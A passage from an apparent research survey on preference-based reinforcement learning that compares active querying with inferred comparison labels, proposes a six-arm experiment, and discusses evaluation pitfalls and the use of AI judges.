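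Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with a conventional ensemble of five networks on twelve simulated tasks. Each task used answers to 68 questions, 60 of which the system chose. They measured how well the reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other questions, and averaged that score over the whole session. Choosing questions actively raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which may be chance (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with actively chosen ones. The way a system learns from answers can therefore matter more than which questions it asks. If the two systems in a test use different learning methods, an effect of the learning method may be mistaken for an effect of the questions or the inferred labels.

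When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from a crowd of human annotators, however, none of the five methods they tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suggest the reason is that the annotators wanted different things, which a single reward function can't represent.

Prior knowledge can also improve active querying. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee. The system infers which features the person paid little attention to, such as the mug's distance from people nearby, and treats their importance as unknown. Choosing questions by expected information then leads it to ask about those features. In simulation, this improved on ordinary active querying by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, Merker and colleagues also told participants which features to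 focus on when comparing trajectories. These explanations and the better-targeted questions each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more.

### Why an informative question may not improve the agent

The answer to a question can greatly improve the reward model's predictions about behaviour that no longer matters. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that has to cross a square to reach a goal. When the system chose questions by disagreement, many of the segments came from parts of the square that the agent had stopped visiting. The answers may have improved the reward model there, but they couldn't help the agent with what it was currently doing.

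Hu and colleagues' remedy is to ask only about recent behaviour, picking segments at random from the agent's last ten or so trajectories rather than by disagreement. Their method also trains the agent more often on recent experience and shortens clips as SURF does. The full method outperformed both SURF and PEBBLE, which chose questions by disagreement, on nine simulated tasks. In tests on walking and running tasks, results got worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history. The method needed both recent questions and training on recent experience to work well, so the choice of questions doesn't explain all of the improvement.

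Inferred pairs can have the same weakness. A ranked list orders clumsy early attempts as finely as recent ones, and most of its labels may soon concern behaviour the agent has abandoned. A system that keeps learning from new experience should therefore build its lists mostly from recent segments. Outdated labels are less of a problem with fixed recordings, where the agent never produces new behaviour, although OPRIDE's results show that some parts of the recordings are still more useful to ask about than others.

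A clearly better reward model may not produce a better agent. Zhou and Biyik's five methods differed widely in how well they predicted answers, but the agents trained on their reward models performed about equally well. A test of inferred comparisons that measures only the reward model's accuracy could find an advantage that disappears once the agent is trained.

### A fairer test

A better experiment would vary the questions and the inferred labels independently. It needs six arms.

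| Questions | Train on answers only | Add inferred pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Plain baseline | Random pairs with inference |
| Actively chosen pairs | Plain active querying | Active querying with inference |
| Ranked list | List questions without inference | LiRE |

The two arms in each row use the same questions, so comparing them shows what the inferred labels add. Comparing the arms in the first column shows the effect of changing the questions. For a designer, the most important comparison is between plain active querying and the best arm in the second column.

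All six arms should draw on the same pool of about a thousand segments. That is small enough for random pairs to allow some inference, but it still gives active querying nearly 500,000 pairs to choose from.

The arms also need to use the same scoring formula, network and number of training steps, not just the same number of passes through the data. If LiRE's formula improves results with random pairs, OPRL and OPRIDE should use it too.

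Inference takes no human effort, so the two arms in each row can use the same human answers, which removes one source of chance differences. Active querying complicates this because adding inferred pairs changes the reward model and therefore the next question. One run should keep the questions fixed to isolate the effect of the inferred labels, and another should let the questions change to show how the combined system would work in practice. The same design could test the rules for deducing comparisons from skips, with a third column for pairs that can be deduced only with those rules.

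Every question should count towards the budget, including skipped ones. In CLARIFY's walker test, people stated a preference for 53% of OPRL's questions. At that rate, it takes about 940 questions to get 500 usable answers, so a study that counts only usable answers leaves out about 440 of the questions people were asked.

Counting questions still isn't quite fair, since some take longer than others. For 500 unrelated pairs, a person has to watch 1,000 clips, which takes 33 minutes if each lasts two seconds. The root version needs only 501 different clips, or about 17 minutes if the person remembers their current favourite well enough not to watch it again. Several people can't share the work on one ranked list, and an active method may make people wait while it selects the next question. The experiment should therefore report minutes of human time as well as the number of questions.

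It should also measure how many inferred labels are right by asking people about a random sample of them. People make mistakes in these checks too. If they agree with a share *a* of the labels and answer wrongly with probability *e*, the share of labels that are right is

$$p = \frac{a - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If people checking the labels agree with 80% of them and are wrong 12% of the time, about 89% of the labels are right. This estimate assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent of the mistakes behind the labels, so the checkers should not be the people whose choices produced the labels. The sample should include labels from short and long chains of inference, because their accuracy may differ.

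*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) provides a simple score for measuring the reward model, the share of all pairs that a model puts in the wrong order. The paper applies this score both to items the model has seen and to items absent from training. Bergström and colleagues also warn that a method designed to find the best few items can order the rest very badly. SeqRank's root version may be such a method, so the experiment should separately report how well each reward model picks out the best segments.

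Finally, comparing the agents' success rates takes many runs, because these rates often had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points or more in SeqRank's robot-arm tests. With a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment needs about 140 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on one task. If the difference is similar across eight tasks, about 18 runs per method on each task are enough.

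### Three ways to get a misleading result

A reward model can look accurate because the test pairs follow from the training pairs. Suppose a researcher sorts 95 segments, labels all 4,465 pairs and sets aside a random fifth of them for testing. About 97% of the test pairs then follow by transitivity from the training pairs. A model that had only memorised the order of those 95 segments would get nearly all of them right, even if it predicted preferences about new behaviour no better than chance. It is better to set aside segments than pairs, and safer still to set aside whole trajectories, since two clips from the same trajectory can overlap.

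Simulated teachers can also make inference look better than it is. Hwang and colleagues' teacher never makes a mistake, so every label that SeqRank infers in the simulated tests is correct. Those tests therefore measure the benefit of extra labels without any harm from wrong ones. LiRE's noise test includes errors, but a more realistic teacher would make more mistakes on close pairs, skip some questions, and sometimes make the same mistake every time a particular detail appears.

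The third problem affects agents that learn from fixed recordings. Their training methods usually discourage actions that are rare in the data, because the agent can't test where those actions lead. If the recordings contain plenty of good behaviour, the agent can succeed by imitating it, whatever the reward is. Yang and colleagues checked for this by training agents with zero reward everywhere, random rewards, and the true reward reversed. The table shows four of their seven tasks.

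| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push an object past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweep an object | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

On the first task, OPRIDE scored hardly better than an agent with no reward. On the ball task, even the reversed reward scored nearly as well. Only the sweeping task clearly separates a good reward from a useless one.

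OPRL scored 10.6 on the first task and 7.4 on the second, far below the zero-reward agent. With only ten answers, OPRL seems to have learned a reward model that made the agent worse. OPRIDE's lead over OPRL is therefore partly due to OPRL scoring lower than it would have if it had ignored its answers. Any test with recorded data should include a zero reward and the true reward for reference, as Zhou and Biyik also did, and leave out tasks where the two give similar results.

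Choi and colleagues chose their recordings with this problem in mind, but on one of their tasks LiRE did better than the true reward. When the robot had to press a button behind a wall, LiRE's agents succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for agents trained on the true reward. LiRE's reward can't be more accurate than the true one, so it was probably easier for the agent to learn from, perhaps because the new formula exaggerates the difference between good and excellent behaviour. Success rates on such a task measure how well a reward works for training, which isn't the same as how accurately it reflects the teacher's preferences.

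### When an AI judge can answer cheaply

If an AI model compares the segments, there is less reason to infer comparisons. Sorting 95 segments takes about 500 comparisons, while asking about every pair takes 4,465. The difference is enormous for a person but often small for a computer, which can also make all the comparisons at once. Asking about every pair also reveals cycles and keeps a mistake about one pair from spreading to others.

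The judge's accuracy then matters more than the number of labels. If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, a label inferred from a chain of two answers is right about 84% of the time, as the earlier calculation showed. An AI judge that matches the person's real preference in more than 84% of such pairs would be a better source of those labels. If it is right less often, inference from human answers is better, at least for short chains. A fair test should therefore include an arm in which the AI judge labels the same pairs that another arm infers.

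Cheap answers don't correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If it favours long texts, asking it about every pair will repeat that bias thousands of times. Human answers are then most valuable for finding where the judge goes wrong, and inference can make them go further. If a person sorts 95 texts by comparing 500 pairs directly, a researcher can infer labels for all 4,465 pairs and use them to check whether the judge ranks long texts too high. The labels aren't independent, so the researcher would need to repeat the exercise with several lists before drawing a firm conclusion.

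Inference can still save money when AI comparisons remain expensive, for example when the judge has to watch hours of video or run a large program to see whether it works. The experiment's budget should then count both computing and human time, since a method that saves a hundred human answers by making a million AI comparisons may not be cheaper.
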